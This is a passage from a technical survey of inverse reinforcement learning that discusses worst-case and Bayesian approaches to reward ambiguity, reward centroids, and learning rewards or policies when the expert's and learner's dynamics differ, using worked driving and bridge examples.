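Regret depends on the scale of the reward. If r fits an optimal expert, so does 1,000r, and every regret under it is 1,000 times as large. Unless the rewards in F are bounded, a policy's worst-case regret is therefore either zero or infinite. In their centroid paper, Lazzati and Metelli construct a target in which every policy has infinite worst-case regret, so the rule cannot rank them. With a soft-optimal expert, F still needs a bound because the shaping in the reward can be arbitrarily large.

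The usual remedy is to require every entry of the reward to lie between −1 and 1. This makes the regret finite, but the choice of bound affects the policy. Suppose we let speed matter three times as much in the road example, so that the motorway returns 30 and the ring road 18 under the speed reward. Under the worst-case rule, the driver now takes the motorway four times in nine and the ring road otherwise, and the worst regret rises from 4 to 6.7. The demonstrations fit both versions equally well, so a good bound depends on outside knowledge, such as a realistic limit on how much an hour's delay can matter to the driver.

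### Why the worst case is hard to compute

For a fixed π, regret is the largest of many linear functions of r, one for each rival policy, so it is convex in r. Minimizing a convex function is easy, but the worst-case rule requires maximizing regret over F, and the maximum lies at a corner of F. For the town with 300 state-action pairs, a box of rewards has 2³⁰⁰ corners, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, before the expert's behaviour rules any out.

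Regan and Boutilier avoid listing the corners by building a list of rewards and rival policies one pair at a time. They start with a few pairs and solve a linear program for the policy with the lowest regret against them. They then search for the reward under which this policy does worst, add that reward and its rival policy to the list, and repeat until the search finds nothing worse. The list usually stays short, but each search is a mixed-integer program with one yes-or-no variable per state-action pair, which can take very long to solve. Letting these variables take fractional values speeds up the search but gives only a lower bound on the true worst case. Maximin avoids this difficulty because finding the lowest return of a fixed policy is a linear problem.

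Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, addresses an easier problem, estimating how much better one given policy is than another. The difference in their returns is linear in r, so Rob-ReL finds its smallest and largest values over F and returns the midpoint. In a simulated road with 12 states, six pieces of feedback about a fictional person's tastes were consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned 0.2, and the true difference was 0.39. The midpoint could be off by at most 0.82, whereas the estimate from an arbitrary fitting reward could be off by 1.64. The guarantee is weak here because the range includes both negative and positive values, so it does not show which policy the person prefers. Lazzati and Metelli leave robust algorithms for other uses, such as planning in a target, to future work.

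### Averaging over a prior

The average rule comes from Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007. Their method starts from a prior over rewards, assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert, and reweights each reward by how well it predicts the demonstrations. It then approximates the average reward by random sampling.

All the rewards in F predict the same behaviour, so demonstrations never change their relative weights. Even with unlimited data, the posterior is the prior restricted to F. The choice of prior therefore still matters, whereas in most statistical problems enough data make it unimportant.

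A designer who only partly trusts the prior can use a compromise. BROIL (Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning), which Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik published in 2020, generalises the Bayesian approach with *risk measures*, which give extra weight to bad outcomes. One common risk measure is the average regret over the worst outcomes that make up a chosen fraction of the probability. In the road example, the lane has a regret of 10 with probability 0.3, so its average over the worst half is 0.3 × 10/0.5 = 6. The ring road's average is 4, so a designer who uses the worst half picks the ring road. Over the worst 80 per cent, the lane's average is 3.75, so the designer picks the lane again. The designer still has to choose the fraction, and the measure still relies on the prior's probabilities.

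### The bias of a uniform prior

If we know nothing about the driver, the obvious prior gives equal weight to every reward whose entries all lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior makes some policies more probable than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. Their example has two states, which we can again call home and office. At home, one action stays there and the other leads to the office. At the office, both actions stay there, each with its own reward. When γ is close to 1, only the long-run reward matters, so staying at home is optimal only if its reward is higher than both of the office's. The three rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, so this has probability 1/3. Each of the two policies that stay at home therefore has probability 1/6, and each of the two that leave has probability 1/3.

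Their alternative is a prior that is uniform over rewards whose value and advantage functions are bounded. With suitable bounds, it gives equal weight to every deterministic policy in the source, and equal weight to every soft-optimal policy in which no action is too rare. The average of the rewards that fit the expert, called the *reward centroid*, then has a closed form. For a soft-optimal expert, each of these rewards is α log π(a|s) plus an averaged shaping term. The prior gives each shaping term the same weight as its negative, so the shaping cancels and the centroid is α log π(a|s). For an optimal expert, the penalties on avoided actions all average to the same number. After rescaling, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others in states the expert visits, and 1/|A| for every action in states it doesn't visit.

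Learning these centroids can take little data because it requires no model of the dynamics. Suppose an optimal driver visits 100 states, each with a probability of at least 5 per cent per trip, and trips are at least 100 steps long. By Lazzati and Metelli's theorem, 185 recorded trips then give the exact centroid with 99 per cent probability. The soft-optimal case needs far more data because it requires the logarithms of small probabilities. In the town with 300 state-action pairs, if every action has a probability of at least 5 per cent, the corresponding guarantee for an error of 0.1 takes about 88 million trips.

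The expression α log π(a|s) is the source advantage function, which Fu and colleagues had found to transfer poorly, as Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge. If the demonstrations cover every state, an optimal expert's centroid also leads the learner to copy the expert, because copying earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

The prior matters a lot in the earlier example where L and R swap effects. Suppose the expert is optimal and L, R, X and Y each have one reward between −1 and 1. With the uniform prior, the average fitting reward makes R better than L in the target by about 5.9, because the rewards at X and Y last forever and so the most likely reason for choosing L in the source is that X is better than Y. With the centroid, whose prior is neutral about policies in the source, L returns 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 in the target and R returns 9, so the learner picks L and loses 9 in true return.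 The worst-case rule picks R five times in six.

Lazzati and Metelli reply that their prior is a mathematical device for treating policies equally when the designer knows nothing else, not a belief about the expert. They note that this equal treatment may not carry over to the target. Copying can also be a sensible fallback. In Villin and colleagues' random environments, a policy copied from one environment did better than a reward learned there. But a designer who wants to copy the expert can do so directly, unless the target adds constraints or starts the learner in states the expert never visited.

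The centroid behaves distinctively in such cases, which the paper's simulations illustrate. The researchers used a ten-by-ten grid in which the four movement actions had reversed effects in the target, sometimes with forbidden cells. Under the centroid policies, the agent tried to replay the expert's actions. These policies resembled a *mimicking policy*, whose occupancy measure is as close as possible to the expert's, except that they treated all visited states as equally important. The main comparison was with this mimicking policy, not with the best policy for a true reward, so the resemblance is not evidence of low target regret.

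### When caution costs more than it saves

The ring road always loses 4. If the probability that the driver wants quiet is q, the country lane loses 10(1 − q) on average, which is less than 4 once q is above 0.6. At q = 0.9 the lane loses 1 on average, so a designer who chooses the ring road to guard against an unlikely mistake gives up an average of 3 per trip. That is not worth it over hundreds of ordinary trips, but it may be for a single trip with a patient on board, if a loss of 10 would be irreversible.

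The worst-case rule also ignores how plausible each reward is, so a reward that nobody believes can change the policy it selects. Suppose we add a driver who detests ring roads, for whom the ring road returns −20 and the other two roads 0. This driver would also have chosen the fast, quiet road in the source, so the reward fits. The selected policy now takes the ring road only 24 per cent of the time and divides the rest equally between the motorway and the lane. Its average loss for the two plausible drivers rises from 4 to 4.76. Removing such rewards requires a judgement about plausibility. That judgement is a crude prior, but it is easier to defend than exact probabilities.

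Caution is most useful when the prior would be a guess and some policy does fairly well under every plausible reward. Without the ring road, the worst-case rule could do no better than toss a coin between the motorway and the lane, which would lose 5 on average whether the driver prefers speed or quiet. One more demonstration, at a junction where the driver must choose between speed and quiet, would then help more than any of the three rules.

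## Learning a reward with a wrong model of the dynamics

IRL algorithms need a transition law to interpret the demonstrations. Sampling errors in that law shrink with more data, but errors from a wrong assumption can remain however much data is collected. For example, a designer may rely on a simulator that overstates the roads' grip, or the expert may have misjudged the grip and driven accordingly.

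*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) treats the expert's reward, the dynamics the expert believes in and the real dynamics as three separate unknowns. A learner needs the believed dynamics to infer the reward, because the expert's choices depend on them. It also needs the real dynamics to predict the results of its own actions when it plans.

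### A sensible detour

Suppose a driver can reach the office over a bridge or by a detour. The detour takes 15 minutes. The bridge takes 10 minutes when it is open and 40 when it is closed, because the driver has to turn back. The driver cares only about time, with a reward of −1 per minute, and believes that the bridge is closed on 30 per cent of days. If that were true, the bridge would take 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 minutes on average, 4 more than the detour. Ignoring discounting, a soft-optimal driver with α = 4 takes the detour 73 per cent of the time.

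The learner knows α and the penalty per minute, and has to infer only whether the driver also likes the detour for its own sake. But it assumes that the bridge closes on 5 per cent of days, so that the bridge route takes 11.5 minutes on average. A driver in a hurry should then prefer the bridge by 3.5 minutes. Because the driver instead prefers the detour by 4 minutes, the learner infers a liking for the detour worth 7.5 minutes.

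In the target, the bridge never closes, and the learner knows this. It compares 10 minutes for the bridge with 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 minutes for the detour, so it takes the detour and loses 5 minutes on every trip.

The learner would make the same false inference whether the 5 per cent figure was its own mistake or the driver's 30 per cent figure was wrong:

| | Learner mistaken | Driver mistaken |
|---|---|---|
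| Real closure rate | 30% | 5% |
| Rate the driver believes | 30% | 30% |
| Rate the learner assumes | 5% | 5% |
| Inferred liking for the detour | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Right rate for inferring the reward | 30% | 30% |
| Right rate for planning in the source | 30% | 5% |

Recorded trips can expose the learner's mistake. In 100 trips, the driver tries the bridge about 27 times and finds it closed about eight times, whereas the learner's model predicts one or two closures. If the driver is mistaken instead, the recorded closures agree with the learner's model, and the learner still infers a false preference even though its model of the roads is correct.

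For rewards over state-action pairs, the error has a simple general form. Write P_E for the dynamics the expert believes in, P̂ for those the learner assumes, and V for the expert's soft value function. One reward that explains the expert's policy under P̂ is

r̂ = r + γ(P_E − P̂)V,

and all the others differ from it by shaping averaged over P̂. In the example, the closure rates differ by 0.25 and a closure costs 30 minutes, so the reward for the bridge is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 too low. This has the same effect as a liking for the detour. The formula resembles the estimation error that Metelli and colleagues bounded, but here more demonstrations don't reduce it.

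For any dynamics the learner assumes, some state-action reward fits the expert's policy exactly, so a good fit is no evidence that the assumed dynamics are right. A learner that plans in the source environment with the same wrong model will also reproduce the expert's behaviour. The error shows only when someone corrects the model or uses the reward in another environment. Fitting a state-only reward is a partial check, because such a reward usually has too few entries to explain the behaviour under the wrong dynamics. But a poor fit could also mean that the expert's reward depends on actions.

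### No tolerance for a wrong transition law

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies which mistaken assumptions an IRL algorithm can tolerate. Let g be the function that maps the expert's true reward R to behaviour, and let f be the function the learner assumes. With unlimited data, the learner returns a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). For f to be *robust* to g, every such R̂ must have the same optimal policies as R. The same must hold when f is correct, so that the expert's behaviour is f(R). Finally, for any behaviour g produces, there must be some reward from which f produces the same behaviour.

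Some mistakes are harmless by this standard. Assuming the wrong entropy weight for a soft-optimal expert only rescales the reward. An algorithm that wrongly assumes the expert is Boltzmann-rational still finds the right optimal policies, as long as the expert takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often.

The theorem applies to every model of behaviour that S'-redistribution leaves unchanged, including models of optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational experts. Such a model is not robust if the assumed transition law differs from the expert's for even one state-action pair.

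The proof compares the dynamics the learner assumes, the dynamics under which the expert acts, and the dynamics under which we evaluate the learned reward. The first two differ, so at least one of them differs from the third. By the transfer impossibility theorem, behaviour under the one that differs is consistent with rewards that have different optimal policies under the third, which violates the definition of robustness.

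The theorem therefore does not isolate the harm done by the wrong assumption. When an expert acts on mistaken beliefs about the dynamics and we judge the learned reward under the real dynamics, even a learner that knew those beliefs exactly could not guarantee the right policy, because the expert's behaviour does not determine the reward precisely enough. In the bridge example, knowing the driver's belief would be enough only because the learner already knows everything about the reward except one number.

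### How large the error can be

The robustness test is pass or fail. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests that almost identical dynamics would presumably lead to similar optimal policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a small error in the dynamics does not guarantee a small error in the reward, at least by their measure of error.

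That measure is the STARC distance, the scale used in their transfer results, which runs from 0 for rewards that rank all policies in the same order to 1 for opposite orders. To compare two rewards under a given transition law and discount factor:

1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, and pick the one with the smallest length as a vector.
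2. Divide each of the two results by its length, unless it is zero.
3. Take half the distance between them.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed law is wrong at all, we can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, whichever law we use for the comparison. They prove the same for a wrong discount factor. They call rewards 0.5 apart nearly orthogonal, but by their formula a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart. Still, a guarantee of 0.5 would be weak, because the all-zero reward is exactly 0.5 from every reward that distinguishes between policies.

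The distance bounds regret from above and below. If a learner switches to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly as its current one, the true return it loses is at most a constant times the product of the distance and the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. The loss from the worst such switch is at least a smaller constant times the same product.

Because these bounds are relative to the range of possible returns, a tiny loss can count as the largest possible error. Suppose a driver believes that a road is equally likely to be clear or jammed, and values a clear run at 1 and a jam at −1. The road is then worth 0 on average, so the driver is indifferent between it and a side street worth 0. A driver with the opposite tastes is indifferent too. If the real odds of a clear road are 51 to 49, the road is worth 0.02 to the first driver and −0.02 to the second.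 The two rewards therefore rank the routes in opposite orders and are a distance of 1 apart, and no algorithm can tell from the drivers' behaviour which reward is right. But the wrong choice loses only 0.02 per trip. For the loss to be 1, the drivers would have to value the outcomes at 50 and −50.

Skalse and Abate use pairs of this kind in their proof. Each pair consists of a reward that averages zero under one law but not under another, and the negative of that reward.

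The distance also depends on how the rewards rank every policy, while a learner that optimises fully needs only the best one. For example, in a task with one state and three actions, the actions might be worth 1, 0.9 and 0 under one reward and 1, 0 and 0.9 under another. The first action is best under both, so the regret is zero, but the distance between the rewards is 0.82.

Another theorem in the paper shows that the learned reward can be far from the true one even when slightly wrong beliefs about the dynamics change the expert's behaviour only slightly. If behaviour varies continuously with the reward, as it does for soft-optimal experts, two policies can be arbitrarily similar while their rewards are a distance of 1 apart. A reward close to zero and its negative are such a pair, because both make the expert act almost at random. Requiring all rewards to have the same length does not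 exclude these pairs, because adding the same large shaping term to both makes up the missing length.

The theorem about wrong dynamics allows any reward over full transitions, with entries of any size. Bounding the entries limits the loss, as it does for transfer, but does not change the theorem's conclusion, because the distance ignores scale. If the reward cannot depend on the next state, S'-redistribution disappears and the theorem no longer applies, but the error γ(P_E − P̂)V remains. A narrower set of rewards might exclude all the harmful pairs, but it must contain the true reward. Skalse and Abate recommend checking learned rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other data, and using algorithms designed to tolerate wrong dynamics, such as one by Viano and colleagues.

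### Estimating the dynamics and the reward together

Instead of assuming a transition law, a learner can try to infer it from the same demonstrations as the reward. Herman and colleagues look for the reward, believed dynamics and real dynamics that together make the recorded trajectories most likely. Apart from the starting state, the log-likelihood of a trajectory is

Σ [log π(a|s) + log P(s'|s,a)],

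where the expert's policy π depends on the reward and the believed dynamics, and P is the real law. The algorithm starts with a rough estimate of the dynamics from the recorded transitions. It then computes the soft-optimal policy for its current estimates, works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the likelihood, adjusts the parameters and repeats.

If the expert's beliefs are correct, the dynamics the expert assumes match the real ones, so the expert's choices are evidence about the real dynamics too. Suppose the recordings contain only three bridge crossings, and the bridge was open each time. Counting transitions suggests that the bridge rarely closes. But if the driver is in a hurry and still avoids the bridge, it probably closes more often than those three trips indicate. Choices like this can help the learner estimate the effects of actions that the expert rarely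 or never takes.

Herman and colleagues tested this in 2016 on a grid made from a satellite image. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest, so the expert had to weigh risky shortcuts against longer, safer routes. The algorithm estimated 45 parameters for the dynamics and two reward weights, one for image brightness and one for the goal. It needed far fewer demonstrations than two methods that estimated the dynamics from the recorded transitions alone, and its estimates of the dynamics and the expert's policy were more accurate.

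The researchers then transferred the learned reward and dynamics to a second satellite image, where the resulting policy predicted the true expert's behaviour better than the other methods' policies. Because they transferred both, better dynamics alone could explain the improvement. The experiments also assumed that the expert knew the true dynamics, so they tested a remedy only for the learner's mistakes about the dynamics, not the expert's. The small number of parameters helped too. Every patch of forest shared the same dynamics, and the reward had only two unknown weights.

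### Tastes or beliefs

If the expert's beliefs may be wrong, the learner has to separate them from the expert's tastes. In the bridge example, let p be the closure rate the driver believes and b the driver's liking for the detour in minutes. The driver prefers the detour by (10 + 30p) − (15 − b) minutes. The observed preference is 4 minutes, so

30p + b = 9.

A driver with p = 0.3 and b = 0 behaves exactly like one with p = 0.05 and b = 7.5, so we cannot tell them apart from any number of trips at this junction. In the town with 100 states and three manoeuvres, unrestricted beliefs would add 29,700 unknowns to the 300 entries of the reward, but the driver's policy provides only 200 numbers.

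Favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann about algorithms that learn a reward and a model of the expert's behaviour from the same data. If such an algorithm favours the simplest combination of the two, there are always degenerate solutions that fit the data without separating the expert's goals from the expert's mistakes.

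*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how the trade-off arises during training. Its method estimates the most probable reward and believed dynamics given the demonstrations and a prior. Without the prior, each update raises the reward for the expert's actions and changes the believed dynamics so that those actions lead to better states. It does the opposite for the learner's own actions. The algorithm then can't distinguish an action with a high reward from one whose outcome the expert was too optimistic about, so the paper argues for constraining both estimates.

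In the bridge example, suppose b and p have bell-shaped priors. The prior for b has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and the prior for p is centred on the learner's own 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The most probable explanation divides the unexplained 7.5 minutes equally, giving a liking of 3.75 minutes and a believed closure rate of 17.5 per cent. In the target where the bridge never closes, the detour counts as 11.25 minutes, so the learner takes the bridge.

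That is right for a driver who overestimated the closures. But a driver who knew the true rate and whose liking for the detour was worth 7.5 minutes would have behaved the same way, and for that driver the bridge is 2.5 minutes worse. If the designer trusts the driver's knowledge more and reduces the standard deviation for p to 1 percentage point, the inferred liking rises to 7.4 minutes and the learner switches back to the detour. As in Bayesian IRL, the answer depends on the prior no matter how many demonstrations there are.

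A learner can avoid this dependence if it knows what the expert wants in some tasks. According to Herman and colleagues, Golub and colleagues (2013) showed that a known reward makes estimates of the dynamics more accurate. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine (2018) used known rewards to infer people's beliefs about the dynamics. Their algorithm takes a person's actions in tasks with known goals and finds the dynamics under which those actions would be close to optimal. It can then use these inferred beliefs to work out what the person wants in other tasks.

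In the bridge example, the learner could observe trips on which it knows that only time matters. It would then know that b = 0 and could infer p = 0.3 from the driver's 73 per cent preference for the detour. This works only if the driver's beliefs stay the same on later trips, but a real driver may learn from each crossing.

If the learner can't find trips with a known goal, a change in the stakes can also separate tastes from beliefs. Suppose roadworks make a closed bridge take up 60 minutes of the driver's time instead of 40, and the driver knows this. If p and b stay the same, the driver who overestimates closures now takes the detour 92 per cent of the time, and the driver who likes the detour takes it 78 per cent of the time.

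## Algorithms for an expert and a learner with different dynamics

Suppose a learner knows that its demonstrations come from a car with better brakes than its own, but not how much better. Any estimate it made of the expert's dynamics would contain some error. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner that can practise only under its own dynamics, P_L, after watching an expert who acts optimally under different dynamics, P_E. The expert and learner share the same true reward, discount factor and starting states.

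### State visits that no policy can match

An ordinary maximum-entropy learner looks for the most random policy whose state-action occupancy measure equals the expert's, together with a reward that makes this policy soft-optimal. If the learner's dynamics differ from the expert's, it usually can't match that measure. State-action visits determine the expert's policy, so the learner would have to follow the same policy, which usually leads to different states under P_L. Viano and colleagues therefore use state-only rewards and match only the state visits.

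Even this can be impossible. In the earlier example, L leads from A to X and R leads to Y. Suppose Y now gives a reward of −1 at every step. The expert's L always reaches X, while the learner's L reaches X only 80 per cent of the time and otherwise leads to Y. To reach X as often as the expert, the learner would have to choose L with probability 1/0.8 = 1.25.

More generally, with a state-only reward, two agents with the same state visits earn the same return. If the expert earns more than any policy can earn under P_L, no learner policy can match the expert's visits. In the example, the expert earns 9 at γ = 0.9 and the learner can earn at most 5.4.

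Viano and colleagues offer a test for whether a match exists. They write the flow of visits between states as linear equations in the learner's action probabilities and compare the ranks of two matrices. But the test doesn't require the probabilities to be nonnegative, so the example passes it with probabilities of 1.25 for L and −0.25 for R, which solve all the equations. Passing is therefore necessary for a match but not sufficient. Their simpler condition, that the matrix of coefficients has full rank, can never hold, because the sum of the flow equations is always a combination of the equations that make the probabilities sum to 1.

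An ordinary learner that can't match the expert always visits X too rarely, so it keeps raising the reward of X and lowering that of Y. It ends up choosing L almost every time, which happens to be right.

The opposite mismatch is more harmful. Suppose the expert always chooses L but reaches X only 80 per cent of the time, while the learner's L always reaches X. The learner can then match the expert's visits exactly by choosing L 80 per cent of the time and R otherwise, so it mistakes the expert's failures to reach X for a weak preference for X. With an entropy weight of 1, it infers that X is worth only 0.15 more than Y per step, when the true difference is 2. Its policy earns 5.4 instead of 9.

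### A bound on the lost return

Viano and colleagues compare this learner with an ideal one that watches an expert under the learner's own dynamics. Let δ again be the largest total variation distance between the two transition laws, and R_max the largest absolute reward. If the expert is optimal and the learner can match the expert's visits, then

lost return ≤ 2γδR_max/(1 − γ)².

In the proof, the learner matches the expert's visits, so it earns the same return as the expert did under P_E. The ideal learner earns the best possible return under P_L, so the loss is the difference between the best returns in the two environments. At each step, the change in dynamics moves at most a share δ of the probability to states whose values differ by no more than 2R_max/(1 − γ). Summing this over time gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

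In the example, δ is 0.2, so the bound is 36, but the loss is 3.6 and no policy could lose more than 18. The bound is ten times the loss because it allows for a mismatch at every step, while the dynamics here differ only at A. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight, but the example supports this only for the bound's linear growth with δ. For a soft-optimal expert, their bound adds a term that grows with the square root of δ and with 1/(1 − γ)³.

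### A game against an opponent

Their robust algorithm prepares the learner for dynamics worse than its own. During training, an opponent takes over the action with probability λ, the *opponent strength*, and picks the action that is worst for the learner. This lets the learner practise for other dynamics without a simulator of them. The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward of each state and repeats three steps:

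1. It computes how often the learner and opponent together visit each state under P_L.
2. It subtracts the expert's visits from these. The result is the gradient, and the algorithm lowers the reward of states with a positive entry and raises the reward of states with a negative one.
3. It solves the game for the new reward. The learner chooses soft-optimally on the assumption that the opponent will make the worst possible reply, and the opponent minimises the learner's value.

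At the end, the opponent disappears and the learner acts alone.

In the second version of the example, where the expert's L sometimes fails, the opponent always chooses R. The learner and opponent together reach X with probability (1 − λ)π(L), which must equal the expert's 0.8. With λ = 0.1, the learner chooses L 89 per cent of the time and loses 2.0. With λ = 0.2, it always chooses L and loses nothing, because the opponent's choices account for the expert's failures and the learner no longer has to treat them as a preference.

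This works perfectly because λ equals δ and because the expert's failures lead exactly where an opponent would send the learner. In general, Viano and colleagues' guarantee for the robust algorithm is weaker than for the ordinary one:

lost return ≤ 2R_max(γδ + λ)/(1 − γ)².

The extra λ covers the difference between the policy that matched the expert with the opponent's help and the policy the learner follows alone. Another bound applies when no policy can match the expert. In that case, an opponent can improve the guarantee only if the expert's dynamics are closer to the worst-case transitions than to the learner's own.

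### Setting the opponent's strength

The experiments used grids in which each move had a fixed probability of sending the agent to a random cell. The probability was between 0 and 20 per cent for the expert and between 0 and 10 per cent for the learner. An opponent that can only pick one of the four moves can't reproduce these jumps, so the tests were less favourable to the algorithm than the example.

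In one test, the learner's noise was 5 per cent, and the ordinary learner's return fell roughly linearly as the expert's noise rose above that. With λ = 0.05, the return began to fall only once the expert's noise passed 10 per cent, and with λ = 0.1, only once it passed 15 per cent. If λ is too low, the return therefore falls much as it does for the ordinary learner.

Setting λ too high does less harm than setting it too low. Where λ = 0.05 was enough to cover the mismatch, the learner did slightly worse with λ = 0.1 than with λ = 0.05. A learner trained against too strong an opponent probably stays further from bad cells than it needs to. When the expert's environment was less noisy than the learner's, return generally stayed high with or without an opponent. The example has the same asymmetry, since an expert with more reliable actions pushed the learner towards the right choice.

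The robust algorithm also did better on a grid whose reward depended on distances to coloured objects, and its advantage was large on a grid with only three reward features. But the main comparisons used the best of four strengths, from 0.05 to 0.2, and finding the best one requires the true reward. In practice, Viano and colleagues suggest estimating the expert's dynamics and setting λ to about the estimated δ, but doing this well is much of the problem.

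The continuous-control test used a point that had to cross a square while avoiding a penalty of up to 80 near the centre. The probability that the point ignored its action and moved a step towards the centre was between 0 and 20 per cent for the expert and up to 10 per cent for the learner. A robust version of another algorithm, relative-entropy IRL, outperformed the ordinary version on average over five runs. Both versions were given seven features that could represent the true reward exactly, so the result is little evidence of how they would perform when nobody knows the right features.

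### A good policy from a wrong reward

The misspecification theorems in the previous section allow no error in the assumed dynamics, whereas Viano and colleagues' bound shrinks smoothly to zero with δ. The results are compatible because they concern different things. Viano and colleagues restrict the reward to states, which removes S'-redistribution. They also measure the return of one policy in one environment, so confusing two almost equally good options lowers the return only slightly. Their guarantee comes from matching the expert's state visits, so it does not depend on recovering the right reward.

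A learner's policy can stay within the bound even when the reward it infers is wrong. Suppose the expert's L reaches X only 40 per cent of the time but is still the expert's best action. An ordinary learner whose L always reaches X matches the expert's visits to X by choosing L 40 per cent of the time, and infers that Y is better than X. Its policy loses 10.8, well within the bound of 108. But another learner that maximised this reward without an entropy bonus would always go to Y and lose 18, the largest loss possible.

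Viano and colleagues also bound the loss from fitting a reward in one environment and using it in another. Even if the reward is fitted in an exact copy of the expert's environment, this bound contains the square root of δ and grows with the size of the learned reward, so it is a much weaker guarantee than the one for matched visits.

The robust algorithm produces a state-only reward, which a learner could reuse under a third set of dynamics. But several rewards can give the same policy, and the one the algorithm returns depends on λ. Viano and colleagues do not guarantee that the reward will work outside the learner's environment.

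### Copying states the learner can reach

Matching is harder still for methods that compare moves from one state to the next, such as GAIfO, a version of GAIL whose discriminator takes the current and next state instead of the state and action. For example, a car with weak brakes can't slow down as much in one second as the expert's car did. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) points out that if the dynamics differ enough, the learner may be unable to reproduce any of the expert's moves. Its solution is to have the learner imitate an intermediate policy, the *advisor*, which looks for reachable states close to the ones the expert reached.

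Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, had used the learner's own best attempts for a similar purpose. Their algorithm, I2L, trains a *critic*, a network that scores states by how closely they resemble the expert's. It keeps the five attempts with the highest average scores and uses AIRL to imitate them. Since the learner produced these attempts itself, they are possible under its dynamics, and their actions are known. Better attempts replace them as the learner improves.

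The tests of I2L used four simulated robots and the states from a single expert demonstration of 1,000 steps. In one test, the learner's gravity was half the expert's.

| Robot | GAIfO, same gravity | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, same gravity | I2L, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 5,082 | 1,518 | 5,240 | 4,155 |
| Walker | 3,122 | 2,995 | 4,107 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 2,121 | 1,683 | 2,751 | 2,566 |
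| Ant | 3,452 | 594 | 3,320 | 1,617 |

I2L kept most of its score on three robots but lost about half on the ant. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because changing gravity can also change the best possible score. When Half-Cheetah's body was made twice as dense, I2L's score fell from 5,240 to 3,975, while the score of a version of GAIL that receives only states fell from 5,974 to 923. With three times the joint friction, Hopper scored 2,084 with I2L and 810 with state-only GAIL. The original GAIL and AIRL, which also received the expert's actions, generally did worse than I2L. Copying those actions helped little because they had different effects for the learner.

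I2L produces only one thing worth keeping, the policy. Its AIRL component learns the soft advantage of the stored attempts, which depends on the learner's dynamics, and its critic becomes uninformative once those attempts resemble the expert's.

Other researchers discard or down-weight demonstrations that the learner can't follow. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes one method that learns a model of which action produces each move and labels a move infeasible if no action produces it. Such a model is hard to learn accurately, so another method instead scores how feasible each demonstration is.

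More recent work has made learning faster or more reliable. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) considers robots whose limb lengths and joint ranges differ from the expert's. Such a robot can't start practising from the expert's poses because its body can't get into them. It learned faster when it started from states that a good policy for its own body visits, but someone must first obtain those states.

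*Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) compares whole stretches of movement and rewards partial similarity, so a learner that can't match the expert exactly still gets a useful signal. Its learner came close to expert performance with demonstrations from a Half-Cheetah with half the normal torso length and from an ant with two disabled legs. SMODICE, an earlier method that matches occupancy measures, stayed well below expert level on Half-Cheetah. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) also reports better results than SMODICE on that test. Both new methods reward resemblance to the expert, which can be the wrong goal if the best behaviour changes with the dynamics.

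### Avoiding actions with different effects

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning*, keep the expert's actions but discourage the learner from using them where they have different effects. They add a multiple of

Φ(s,a,s') = log P_E(s'|s,a) − log P_L(s'|s,a)

to AIRL's reward. If braking is ten times as likely to cause a skid for the learner as for the expert, a skid adds −ln 10, or about −2.3. Averaged over the learner's next states, Φ is zero where the dynamics agree and negative everywhere else.

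The algorithm computes Φ from two classifiers, so it doesn't need to model either transition law. The first classifier uses the state, action and next state to estimate the odds that a step came from the expert's data. The second estimates the same odds from the state and action alone. Φ is the logarithm of the first odds minus the logarithm of the second. For example, if the odds are 1 to 2 for braking and 1 to 20 for braking followed by a skid, Φ is ln(1/20) − ln(1/2) = −ln 10.

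Liu and colleagues tested the method by training policies for ants with one or two crippled legs, using 40 expert trajectories from an ordinary ant. The method outperformed AIRL, state-only AIRL, GAIfO and three other methods, and its lead was larger with two crippled legs. In another test, an obstacle blocked Half-Cheetah from running backwards. The method even beat a policy trained on the true reward, because that policy had learned to run backwards and got stuck, while the imitator had learned from the demonstrations to run forwards.

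The method assumes that any transition possible for the learner is also possible for the expert, and it works best when the learner can avoid the transitions whose probabilities have changed. Suppose that, for the expert, action L reaches state X and action R reaches state Y 90 per cent of the time, and that the two actions swap effects for the learner. The average of Φ is then −1.76 for both actions, so it doesn't help the learner choose between them. The theory bounds how closely the learned policy would match the expert if it ran in the expert's environment, but it leaves open the most important question, which is how much return the policy earns in the learner's environment. The algorithm returns a policy, and its reward includes a penalty specific to this pair of environments.

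### One policy for many environments, or permission to stop

RIME, which Jongseong Chae and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains one policy to work under a range of dynamics. Liu and colleagues note that it needs experience from several source environments. RIME does not learn a reusable reward, so if the policy fails in a new environment, the learner has no goal to use in planning a new policy.

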